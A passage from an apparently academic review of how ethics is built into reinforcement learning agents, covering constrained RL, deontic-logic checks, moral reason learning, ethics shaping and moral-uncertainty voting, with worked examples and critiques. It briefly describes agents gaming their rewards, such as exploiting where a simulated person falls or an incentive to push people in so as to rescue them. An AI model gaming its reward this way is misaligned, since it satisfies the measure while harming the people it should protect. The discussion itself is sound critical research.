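If the robot knew the result of every action, a designer could forbid an act by giving it a penalty larger than anything the robot could gain from it. Under uncertainty, any finite penalty leaves some level of risk that the robot will accept, as it did when it woke a patient on about every tenth delivery. With an infinite penalty, every action that has any chance of the forbidden result has an expected return of minus infinity. In a hospital that probably includes standing still, so all the actions tie, and the robot has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of the forbidden result to the certainty of it.

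A designer could instead forbid only actions whose risk exceeds some threshold. But each movement in a ten-movement delivery can stay below the threshold while the delivery as a whole is too dangerous. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the same problem in 2006 for moral theories with absolute prohibitions, since two acts can each fall below the threshold while the pair exceeds it. The limit therefore has to apply to the robot's whole course of action.

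Constrained reinforcement learning does this. The designer records harm in a separate signal, the cost $c$, and sets a bound $d$ on its expected total. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect the bound:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_{t}\Big] \le d.$$

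In the medicine robot example without discounting, the short way earns 16 and wakes a patient one time in ten, while the long way earns 10 and wakes nobody. Suppose the bound is an average of 0.05 wakings per delivery. If the robot takes the short way with probability $m$, it causes $0.1m$ wakings and earns $10 + 6m$ per delivery on average. The bound allows $m$ to be at most 0.5, so the best permitted policy is to choose the route by tossing a coin before each delivery. This policy earns 13 on average and wakes a patient on about one delivery in twenty.

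The designer now sets an acceptable number of wakings instead of a penalty for each one. Many algorithms for such problems calculate the corresponding penalty themselves. Here it is 60, the penalty at which the two routes are equally good. If a manager doubles the deduction for each step, the penalty rises to 120 and the number of wakings stays the same. With an ordinary penalty, the same change would have led to more wakings.

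The bound still won't satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to wake a patient for convenience. It works as an allowance, and the robot uses all of it because wakings within the allowance carry no penalty. A bound of zero would be a prohibition, but no policy can meet it if even the long way carries a tiny risk of waking someone. The designer must still define a waking, choose the bound, and decide which patients and what period it covers. If it covers the whole ward, the robot may end up waking the same patient every time, the one whose bed is nearest the lift.

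Roff suggests relaxing the instruction to maximise. An agent could become sated and stop seeking reward once it has enough. For instance, a robot might earn nothing for greeting patients after the tenth greeting of the day. This would prevent some excesses, but the designer must decide how much is enough, and below that point the robot still maximises.

### What does one number leave out?

The objection from Knoks and Slavkovik would apply even if a reward led to the right behaviour in every case. They start from metanormative theory, which studies the concepts that morality shares with other standards, such as law and self-interest. Philosophers in this field sort the concepts into four main classes, and Knoks and Slavkovik ask which of these apply to the parts of a reinforcement learning system:

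| Class | Examples | An action in a given state | A policy | A reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | Right, wrong, required | Right if it belongs to the optimal policy | Right if optimal | Does not apply, since rewards come in degrees |
| Evaluative | Good, bad, better | Good if its reward is positive, or if it belongs to the optimal policy | Better if its return is higher | An amount of goodness or badness |
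| Fittingness | Justified, appropriate | Fitting if it belongs to the optimal policy | Fitting because it maximises reward | Does not apply |
| Reason-based | A reason for or against | Does not seem to apply | Has reasons for and against it | Perhaps a reason for or against an action |

Fittingness concerns whether someone responds to a situation in the right way. Suppose two people donate to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Both do the right thing, but only the first responds appropriately. In the table, the only reason an agent's action can be fitting is that it helps to maximise the reward.

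Knoks and Slavkovik's main objection, which concerns the last column, is that a single reward for each action allows only one respect in which the action can be good or bad. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is good in one respect, because it is pleasant, and bad in another, because it damages your health. They also doubt that reasons are just numbers that we can always add up, since promises and harms seem to be different kinds of reason.

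The formula can contain a separate term for each moral consideration, but the agent receives only the total. Suppose a robot earns 50 for helping a patient who has fallen and loses 5 for missing a visit it had promised to someone else. It receives 45, the same as for a slightly smaller good deed that broke no promise, so the total does not show that a promise was broken. But a person who missed dinner with a friend to save a drowning child would still owe the friend an apology, because the promise remains a reason even when something else outweighs it.

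The hospital needs the separate terms if it wants the robot to apologise or explain itself, but not if it cares only about the decision. For this reason Knoks and Slavkovik prefer designs that keep several rewards apart, though they criticise one that always ranks the values in the same order. A child's life outweighs a promised dinner, but in another situation a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

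Other philosophers doubt that all values fit on one scale. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Suppose a robot could check on sleeping patients every hour, for their safety, or leave them alone, for their privacy, and the staff think neither plan is better. A slightly quieter motor would make the visits a little less annoying, but the staff may well deny that it would make them the better plan. Numbers can't represent this view, because if neither plan is better, $u(\text{visits}) = u(\text{privacy})$, and any increase in $u(\text{visits})$ would then make the visits better.

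The staff could be wrong about this. One plan might be slightly better without their knowing it, or, as John Broome has suggested, it might be vague which is better. The robot still has to act tonight, and if the two plans really are incommensurable, a designer who picks one arbitrarily hasn't made a mistake about tonight. But if the designer picks by setting an arbitrary weight on privacy, that weight will also decide other cases, including some where the staff have firm views, such as whether to look in on a patient who has just had surgery.

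### Can logic check and correct a policy?

If duties fit badly into a reward, a designer can put them somewhere else. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas use the reward only for the agent's job and state its duties in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital across a small grid. It earns 10 points at the hospital, loses 1 everywhere else, and goes off course on 30% of its moves because of the wind. The policy with the highest return almost always takes it over a playground. The duty to avoid the playground is

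$$\otimes[\alpha\ \textit{s-stit}: P_{\geq 0.75}(\neg\Diamond\,\text{playground})],$$

which means that the agent $\alpha$ ought to follow a strategy that gives it at least a 75% chance of never entering the playground. The duty can't require certainty, because in that wind no policy avoids the playground with a probability above 0.998. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas think that a real threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk the people concerned will accept.

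Their first algorithm checks whether an agent's best policy fulfils a duty. It finds the policy with the highest return, deletes every action that policy doesn't take, and uses a standard program to calculate probabilities in the remaining model. They tried it on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions. The obligation checks they report times for took between 21 and 25 seconds each on an old processor.

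The second algorithm corrects a policy that fails the check. While the chance of fulfilling the duty is below the threshold, it adjusts the probability of each action in the direction that raises that chance fastest. Once the chance is high enough, it adjusts the probabilities to raise the return instead, and it keeps alternating between the two. The drone's original policy had an expected return of 142. The corrected policy avoided the playground about 75% of the time, with a return of almost 120. Averaging the two directions instead of alternating made the drone avoid the playground almost always, but its return fell below 110.

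Another experiment compared this with blocking forbidden actions. In 24 randomly generated grids, the agent had a duty to stay away from coins that its reward encouraged it to collect. A filter called a shield blocked any action that would break the duty. The shielded agent behaved well, but when it learned from the reward alone, its policy didn't improve. Without the shield, it would have fulfilled the duty less than 20% of the time on average, so an agent like this needs its shield for as long as it runs.

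Makarova and Abbas build the duty into the learning. Their algorithm starts with a policy that fulfils the duty and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it considers only the actions that keep the chance of fulfilling the duty high enough, and it switches to a new action only if the return rises. They prove that the final policy fulfils the duty and that no single permitted switch can improve it. A better policy may still exist if reaching it takes several switches at once. In a test with six states, the algorithm got stuck on a policy that wasn't the best for this reason. Adding random switches helped, but for one of the two duties tested, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting.

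The logic behind both methods is accurately named Expected Act Utilitarianism. It defines an agent's obligations as whatever all its optimal strategies guarantee, and a strategy is optimal if it has the highest expected utility. Taken literally, this means that a drone whose best strategy crosses the playground has no obligation to avoid it. Makarova and Abbas therefore distinguish the reward for the drone's job from a second, implicit utility that grounds its duties. They admit that this may be circular. If no step-by-step reward can produce the second utility, someone has to specify which courses of events are best, probably with a logical formula. But the utility was supposed to explain why that formula is a duty.

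In practice, the algorithms that change the policy need only the formula and its threshold, not the second utility. A Kantian could therefore use these algorithms and ignore the theory behind them.

### Can an agent learn moral reasons?

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) tries to avoid committing to any ethical theory. People often act well without knowing which theory is correct, because they respond to reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that people dying is a reason to donate to a medical charity, even though they disagree about why.

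Dargasz's agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may fall into the river and drown, and the agent may knock someone off the bridge as it crosses. It represents reasons as default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them:

$$\delta_1: \text{person on bridge} \rightarrow \text{do not push}, \qquad \delta_2: \text{person in water} \rightarrow \text{rescue}.$$

The agent starts with no rules. When it acts badly, a "moral judge" tells it which obligation it missed and which fact gave rise to that obligation. The agent adds this as a new rule and ranks it above the rules it had just followed. If an obligation is a prohibition, such as not pushing people, a shield removes risky actions while the agent continues its delivery. If it is a task, such as a rescue, a separate neural network takes control until the task is done.

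In the main test, the judge taught the agent to rank rescue above not pushing. Over 1,000 runs on a small grid, the agent delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs where someone fell in. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always when the two duties conflicted, as the judge had taught it to do.

Dargasz compared it with an agent that maximised a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. That agent also delivered every package, rescued people in all 874 runs in which someone fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that people on this map drowned slowly enough for it to wait a moment for the bridge to clear. It had also learned where one passer-by would fall, and it waited there.

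Dargasz argues that such lessons would be useless or harmful elsewhere, because real people don't always fall in at the same place. A further test gives this some support. After Dargasz moved the dangerous spot on another map, the weighted agent carried out only 61 of 791 rescues. The agent with reasons also did badly, with 99 of 396, because its rescue network had memorised the old location too. However, Dargasz could retrain that network alone, whereas the weighted agent had to learn everything again.

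Ignoring the details of a situation can also be a moral failing. In another version of the test, a person in the water had a 30% chance of drowning at each step, and a collision on the bridge had a 50% chance of pushing someone in. Dargasz placed the agent in the conflict 1,000 times. It rushed to the rescue every time, but saved the person in only 413 cases and pushed someone off the bridge in 450. Dargasz still considers the agent's reasoning sound, because the judge didn't know the probabilities, but acknowledges that it invites the charge of fanaticism often made against strict deontologists. I think the charge is fair. A fixed ranking that ignores how likely a rescue is to succeed is itself a disputed moral position, so this agent is less neutral between theories than it was meant to be.

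Virtue ethics is hard to state precisely because it emphasises people and their traits rather than single actions, though it might seem a better way to avoid rankings and sums. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, propose a machine that sees someone act, admires the action, and studies that person to learn the trait behind it. Like Kaas's simulated exemplars, this replaces a definition of virtue with examples. However, their formal account of admiration relies on a utility for states of the world, so the designer has to supply numbers before the machine can admire anyone.

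### Do these designs bring the explication problem back?

These methods largely depend on someone defining the moral terms in advance. In a grid, a designer can label a square "playground" or tell the agent that a person is in the water. A robot beside a real river has to distinguish someone who is drowning from someone who is swimming, and a rule about rescue depends on how well it does so. The designer also has to set the threshold for the playground and rank the duties. Dargasz hopes that human judges will eventually supply the reasons case by case, but the judge in the tests was a program with fixed rules, so someone had already defined the terms.

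The reward problem also returns, because a neural network still has to learn what each duty requires in practice. Dargasz rewarded the rescue network only when nobody was left in the water. A reward for each rescue would probably have taught it to push people in so that it could pull them out. The network responsible for not pushing people learned to avoid collisions, but the judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge whenever someone was on it. The judge therefore kept correcting the agent's reasons, although these were already right and the fault was in the reward.

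Stating duties separately still lets people read a rule and object to it in advance. Parents who live near the playground can object to a 25% chance that the drone will fly over it, even if they don't know how many points the drone gets for reaching the hospital.

A utilitarian designer could put everything into the reward, without the thresholds and rankings. Gabriel is probably right that this makes utilitarian theories easier to build in. But the designer would still have to define welfare and measure it for every patient, and utilitarians disagree about how to do that. Bentham thought only the amount of pleasure mattered, while John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind than others.

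## What happened when researchers put ethics into the reward?

Some designers keep duties separate from the reward, but most experimenters have turned an ethical goal into numbers and used a standard algorithm to maximise them. The agent usually moves around a gridworld, a small map of squares, and experiments often compare an agent that has an ethical reward with one rewarded only for doing its job. The agent with the ethical reward usually behaves better, as expected from how training works. The more useful questions are who chose the numbers, what they were, and how much the result depended on them.

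### Can an agent ask which ethics is right?

In 2016 Abel and colleagues tried out their agent that treats the true ethical utility function as a hidden fact about the world. One of their two dilemmas, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion, who always answers correctly. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else earns 0. The expected returns are:

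$$\text{bake: } 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{kill: } 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5, \qquad \text{ask: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.$$

The best policy is to ask and then act on the answer. Armstrong had worried that agents that maximise a mixture of possible utilities, and revise the mixture as they learn, can have a reason to avoid asking. In the 2016 design, the objective stays the same and only the agent's estimate of it changes, so the agent can't make its goal easier to reach by staying ignorant.

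The example is less reassuring without the companion, because the agent then kills three people. Killing has an expected return of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for baking a cake. The reward includes no penalty for killing people when killing is wrong. A penalty of 3 would lower the expected return of killing to 0, and the agent would bake a cake instead. In the original example, asking the companion carries no penalty either, and the agent would stop asking if a question reduced its return by more than 0.5.

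In the other dilemma, Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short way leads through the fire, which has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The long way is safe for the robot, but there is a 5% chance that the object burns first. The robot isn't told whether the person cares more about the object or the robot, but it can ask. It earns 10 for fetching the object quickly and 6 for fetching it slowly. It loses 0.5 for asking and 10 if the object burns. If the robot burns, it loses 20 if the person cared more about the robot and 5 if the person cared more about the object.

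Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask first, and otherwise it should go straight in. By their published figures, the long way is worth 5.7, and the short way is worth 6.5 if the object matters more. If both preferences are equally likely and there is no discounting, asking first is worth $-0.5 + (5.7 + 6.5)/2 = 5.6$, slightly less than taking the long way without asking. However, the figure of 5.7 leaves out the penalty for a burnt object. Including it lowers the long way to 5.2 and asking to 5.35, so asking is best, but only by 0.15, and that margin depends on numbers the researchers picked by hand.

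Neither dilemma tested learning by trial and error. The researchers had a complete model of each one and calculated which of three policies was best. They also argue that an agent of this kind would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because it avoids gathering information in ways that would greatly reduce its reward. That is true only if the agent already thinks it likely enough that the experiments are very bad. In Cake or Death without the companion, an even chance that killing was wrong did not stop the agent from killing.

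### Can ordinary behaviour supply the ethics?

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) wanted to spare designers the work of listing ethical situations. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. If so, the designer of a shopping robot only has to write a reward for shopping. The ethical part can come from records of people walking around a shopping district for any purpose.

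Their method uses these records to estimate $P_H(a \mid s)$, the probability that a person takes action $a$ in situation $s$. It compares this with $P_Q(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent currently does so, and adds an extra reward:

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D(s) & \text{if } P_Q(a \mid s) > P_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a \mid s) < \tau_n,\\ \;\;\,c_p D(s) & \text{if } P_Q(a \mid s) < P_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a \mid s) > \tau_p,\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

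$D(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's probabilities differ from people's in situation $s$. The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to zero and $\tau_p$ is high, so the agent loses reward for doing what people almost never do and gains reward for doing what nearly everyone does. Both adjustments shrink as the agent acts more like the people in the records. The designer sets the thresholds and the two scaling factors, $c_n$ and $c_p$.

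In one test, a robot crosses a grid of 10 by 10 squares to fetch some milk. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for every other move. The grid also holds 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The task reward ignores the babies, and 48,620 different routes are equally short, so the robot has many chances to be considerate without taking longer. A robot trained with the extra reward learned to hurt fewer babies and comfort more of them than a robot trained without it. It also comforted more than the simulated people did, because it planned its route while they wandered at random.

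Two further tests used a driving simulator, with a penalty of 20 for a collision and a reward of 0.5 for driving straight. In the first, injured cats lay in the road, and the agent with the extra reward hit far fewer of them without a significant increase in collisions. In the second, elderly people with dementia were trapped in traffic, and the car could rescue them by driving through their position. The agent with the extra reward rescued many more people, though its task reward was slightly lower. It learned from the behavioural data that driving through an occupied position was wrong in the first test and right in the second.

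However, Wu and Lin generated the data from rules they had written themselves, such as avoiding quiet babies with a probability of 0.95, or avoiding cats first and other cars second, rather than collecting it from people. The tests therefore show that an agent can learn a designer's rules from examples, but they don't test the assumption that most real behaviour is ethical. The agents used for comparison had no information about cats or babies, so they were easy to beat.

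The method also treats rare behaviour as wrong and common behaviour as right. If most visitors to a hospital walk past a confused patient, a robot loses no reward by doing the same. If the robot reverses out of a narrow room, it may lose reward because people rarely walk backwards.

### What happens when moral learners play against each other?

A considerate agent may do badly if the agents around it are selfish. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) studied this in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using pairs of agents that learn by playing simple games for 10,000 rounds. In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, knowing only what each did in the round before.

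In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best known of the three games, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and each gets 1. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both, and each gets 5, but a player who cooperates alone gets only 1.

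A selfish agent maximises these payoffs and serves as the baseline. Each moral agent learns instead from a reward that represents a moral view. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their formulas give the following rewards:

| Agent | Both cooperate | Only this agent cooperates | Only this agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian (total payoff) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
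| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 if the other player cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | −5 if the other player cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue: equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Virtue: kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtue: half equality, half kindness | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The table shows some of the risks without a simulation. In any single round, a utilitarian agent gets a higher reward by cooperating, whatever the other player does, and a selfish agent gets a higher payoff by defecting. If both learn this, the selfish agent gets 4 points per round and the utilitarian gets 1. The utilitarian's reward can't discourage this, because it depends only on the total points. The equality agent gets the maximum reward for mutual defection, although both players would be better off cooperating. The deontological agent gets the same reward whether it cooperates with a persistent defector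 or defects. Its only rule is to return cooperation, which many Kantians would consider a small part of duty.

Tennant and colleagues judge the outcomes by the total payoff, the equality of the payoffs, and the lower of the two payoffs, each summed over all rounds. The utilitarian agent is rewarded for the total payoff and the equality agent for equality, so each has a built-in advantage on that measure. The lower payoff is a more independent test because it shows when one player exploits the other. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi later moved from pairs to mixed populations.

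The moral agents in these games have no task other than acting morally, so the size of the penalty matters much less than it does for the hospital robot. Tennant and colleagues set it to 5, about the highest payoff in any game, but a deontological agent that learned perfectly would behave the same way with a penalty of 1. When an agent also has another task, the designer has to decide how much the ethical reward should count.

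### How large must the ethical reward be?

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, separate two tasks that designers often treat as one. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge into a reward. Ethical embedding combines that reward with the reward for the agent's job so that the agent learns to behave ethically.

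To specify the ethical reward, the researchers describe a moral value such as civility by a set of norms and a scoring function. The norms prohibit, permit or oblige certain actions, and the scoring function rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The reward is the sum of a normative part, $R_N$, which gives −1 for each violation of a norm, and an evaluative part, $R_E$, which gives a praiseworthy action its score. A blameworthy action that no norm prohibits earns 0. The researchers include the evaluative part because some actions, such as acts of charity, are good without being obligatory.

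A policy counts as ethical if it never violates a norm and earns as much praise as any policy can. Among the ethical policies, the designer wants the one that does the job best, which they call ethical-optimal. To get it, the embedding gives the agent a weighted sum of the job's reward, $R_0$, and the ethical reward:

$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E).$$

In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy is possible, there is always a weight for the ethical reward that makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal.

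The proof is short. Let $V_0$ be a policy's return from its job and $V_e$ its ethical return, and let stars mark the ethical-optimal policy. An unethical policy $\rho$ may have a higher job return, but its ethical return is lower. The ethical-optimal policy beats it whenever

$$w > \frac{V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{*}}{V_e^{*} - V_e^{\rho}}.$$

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so these ratios have a maximum, and any weight above it makes an ethical policy score higher than every unethical one. The ethical policies all have the same ethical return, so the job's reward determines which of them scores highest.

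Because checking every policy would take far too long, the algorithm finds only the policies that are best for at least one weight, which form the convex hull. As the weight rises from zero, each new best policy has a higher ethical return than the one before. The last change is from the second most ethical policy on the hull to the most ethical one, so the algorithm only has to find the weight at which those two tie. With $n$ policies on the hull, the calculation takes roughly $n \log n$ times as long as ordinary planning with a single reward.

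They demonstrate this with the public civility game. Two agents walk to their destinations, and some rubbish blocks the path of one of them. That agent can push the rubbish aside, perhaps hitting the other agent, or take it to a bin. It earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.7. In the 2021 version, it also earns 10 for using the bin and loses 10 for hitting the other agent. The convex hull contains three policies:

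| Policy | Return from the job | Ethical return | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Obey the norm against hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last threshold is $(1.43 - 0.59)/(2.4 - 1.2) = 0.7$. With a weight of 0.71, a Q-learning agent settled on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The returns imply that the uncivil policy reaches the destination in four steps and the civil one in six.

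The 2022 version gives the same ethical judgements rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, so the weight has to exceed 7 instead of 0.7. One passage still gives the weight as 0.71, apparently left over from the earlier version. An agent trained with that weight would learn to push the rubbish aside and risk hitting its neighbour, because with the smaller rewards this uncivil policy is best for any weight below 5.2.

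Calculating the weight is better than guessing it. If someone raised the reward for arriving from 20 to 200 in the 2021 version, the weight would have to exceed about 6. A designer who had set the weight by hand might not notice that 0.71 was no longer enough, but the algorithm would calculate the new threshold.

### What does the guarantee assume?

The guarantee's value depends on the quality of the ethical reward, which the 2021 paper takes as given. The 2022 paper proves that maximising this reward leads to behaviour that fits the designer's norms and scores, but not that the norms and scores fit civility. In the game, civility amounts to the judgements that hitting someone is bad and using the bin is good. If the rubbish could also block a third person's door, the agent would have no ethical reason to avoid that. Raising the weight on the ethical reward would only make the agent follow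 this incomplete account more strictly.

The requirement that an ethical policy exists is also demanding, because in the 2022 version such a policy must have no chance of violating any norm. If a norm forbids waking patients and even the long way through the ward carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of waking someone, the robot has no ethical policy and the theorem doesn't apply. The same is true if the most praiseworthy action breaks a norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set moral dilemmas aside, citing Stuart Russell's argument that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that decides it wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

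They also introduce praise to represent actions that are good but not obligatory, yet count a policy as ethical only if it earns as much praise as possible. The agent therefore has to do every available good deed, however much its job suffers. This adds two steps in the civility game, but in a hospital where there is always another walking stick to pick up, the robot might never deliver the medicine. The researchers admit that their definition seems restrictive, but say the guarantee requires it.

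The designer needs a complete model of the environment to compute the convex hull. The agent in the game learned by trial and error, but only after the algorithm had used the transition probabilities to set the weight. In a real hospital, nobody knows those probabilities exactly. The method also covers only one moral value at a time, and the researchers suggest extending it by ranking values.

### How can a reward combine rival moral theories?

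A designer may not know which moral theory to put into the reward. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory its own reward function, $W_i$, and a credence, $C_i$, which is the probability that the theory is right. The simplest way to combine them is to add the rewards, weighted by credence:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a,s').$$

This works only if all the theories use a common scale. Suppose a utilitarian reward is −1 for each person who gets hurt, and a deontological reward is −1 for each person the agent actively harms. Multiplying the utilitarian reward by a million wouldn't change how it ranks actions, but it would make it outweigh the deontological reward whenever the two conflict. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that no fact about ethics settles how many injuries are as bad as one violated duty. They therefore propose making a theory's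 influence depend on its credence and not on the size of its rewards, and compare two voting methods meant to do this.

The tests use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent diverts it towards a single bystander. The utilitarian reward is −1 for diverting the trolley and −$X$ for doing nothing. The deontological reward is −1 for diverting it and 0 for doing nothing, because it counts only harm that the agent causes.

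Nash voting assigns a separate learner to each theory. Each learner gets the same budget of votes per episode, and the method multiplies its votes by the credence in its theory. When an episode has only one decision, each learner uses all its votes on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins however many people are on the track. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the number of people in the second was unknown, the learners saved some votes for higher stakes, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

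Variance voting leaves no room for tactics. It calculates $Q_i(s,a)$, the return that theory $i$ assigns to each action given what the agent will do afterwards, and puts these values on a comparable scale:

$$z_i(a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average value for the actions in that state, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its values between actions, averaged over the states the agent meets. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The method multiplies each theory's scaled value $z_i(a)$ by that theory's credence, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.

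Because $\sigma_i$ is an average over many situations, a theory has more influence in situations where more is at stake by its standards. Suppose an agent faces only trolley decisions, half with two people on the track and half with ten. Then $\sigma$ is about 3.2 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The agent diverts the trolley to save two people only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.86, but it diverts the trolley to save ten if that credence is above 0.42.

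Nash voting and variance voting also differ in a version with three options. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two bystanders, or do nothing. The utilitarian rewards are −1, −2 and −$X$, and the deontological ones are −4, −1 and 0. Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise, but agents using Nash voting almost never chose it. Instead, they pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence. Agents using variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close.

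A weakness of variance voting is that adding an option neither theory would recommend can change the agent's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action with a reward of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent then did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. With ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert it would rise from 0.42 to about 0.78. The −300 greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian values, so the difference between one injury and ten becomes relatively small.

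Nash voting didn't have this problem, but its training was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman also suspect that it can choose an action that ranks below the same alternative under every theory. They relate these flaws to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which implies that no deterministic method can avoid both kinds of flaw unless one theory always determines the choice.

These experiments are more informative about the choice of method than a comparison with an agent that has no ethics would be, but they still depend on numbers the researchers supplied, such as the −4 for pushing the man. Once the variances stabilize, variance voting also becomes an ordinary weighted sum, with weights $C_i/\sigma_i$. Many deontologists would object to that because a large enough utilitarian benefit can then outweigh a prohibition. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose their weight to prevent this trade-off,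 which they can do because they have already decided which objective comes first.

### Can scientific models supply the numbers?

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, think programmers are badly placed to decide, for example, whether the penalty for a medical drone being a minute late should be 10 or 50. They think programmers should use mathematical models that specialists in the field already trust. They mention an earlier experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to design a good reward for a grid of just 4 by 4 squares.

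The researchers compared the two approaches in three tasks, each with a drone crossing a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They made five random grids for each task. A single programmer wrote five successive rewards by hand for each task, adjusting the numbers after seeing how the drone behaved. With one modelled reward per task, this made 90 experiments.

| Task | Best reward set by hand | Reward from a model | Result for the modelled reward |
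|---|---|---|---|
| Drop aid where a disaster does most damage | 10 for a badly affected area, 100 for arriving, −1 otherwise | Predicted deaths × people affected × cost of damage | More total damage relieved than the hand-set average in four of five grids |
| Cross a game reserve without disturbing animals | −50 for scaring animals away, 10 for arriving | Change in a model of predator and prey populations | No disturbance in any grid, significantly better than the hand-set rewards |
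| Take a defibrillator to a patient | −1 per square | The patient's expected survival rate | As good as the best hand-set rewards |

The modelled rewards also include 50 points for arriving, a number the researchers chose themselves. In the defibrillator task, the expected survival rate after $t$ minutes is $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$, or about 55% after one minute, 21% after five and 14% after ten. This formula includes medical knowledge that a flat penalty lacks, but the knowledge made little difference because both rewards favour the shortest route.

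The comparison favours the modelled rewards, because Rigley and colleagues measured success with the same models. They scored the disaster drones by predicted damage and the medical drones by expected survival. Some hand-set rewards still beat the modelled one in the disaster task. This may be because the modelled reward subtracts the highest possible value at every step, to stop the drone from circling over badly affected areas. Nearly every step is then a loss, which encourages short routes even when a longer one would relieve more damage.

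The results do support the complaint about hand-set numbers. Different attempts by the same programmer led to quite different behaviour in many of the grids, and drones penalised for disturbing animals often disturbed them anyway. A scientific model can also correct a programmer's factual mistakes, such as which parts of a reserve are most sensitive.

A model doesn't remove the moral choices, though. The disaster reward multiplies three predictions together, so doubling the cost of the damage in an area raises its priority as much as doubling the number of deaths. Rigley and colleagues took the three formulas from a study, but the decision to multiply them was their own, on the assumption that the three quantities were equally important. A disaster planner who thinks that lives matter more than buildings would have to change the reward.

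### Do the results carry over to other settings?

Almost every team has tested its method in its own environment. Wu and Lin rejected Cake or Death and Burning Room because they have so few states, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapted a game from their own earlier work. These papers don't show whether variance voting would help the robot that fetches milk, or whether data on ordinary behaviour would help with a trolley problem. Ecoffet and Lehman noted that little work had tried to scale up, and suggested adding rewards for the welfare and rights of other characters to existing video games. The review by Vishwanath and colleagues covers many more papers, but their methods were also tested separately, so the results aren't comparable either.

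The usual baseline is also weak. It is an agent that knows nothing about babies, so beating it shows only that the ethical reward has some effect. A tougher baseline would be a robot that can't enter a square with a quiet baby in it, a rule a programmer could write in a few minutes. If the ethical reward did no better than that rule, its main advantage would have to be in situations the programmer hadn't foreseen, and few of the experiments include any.

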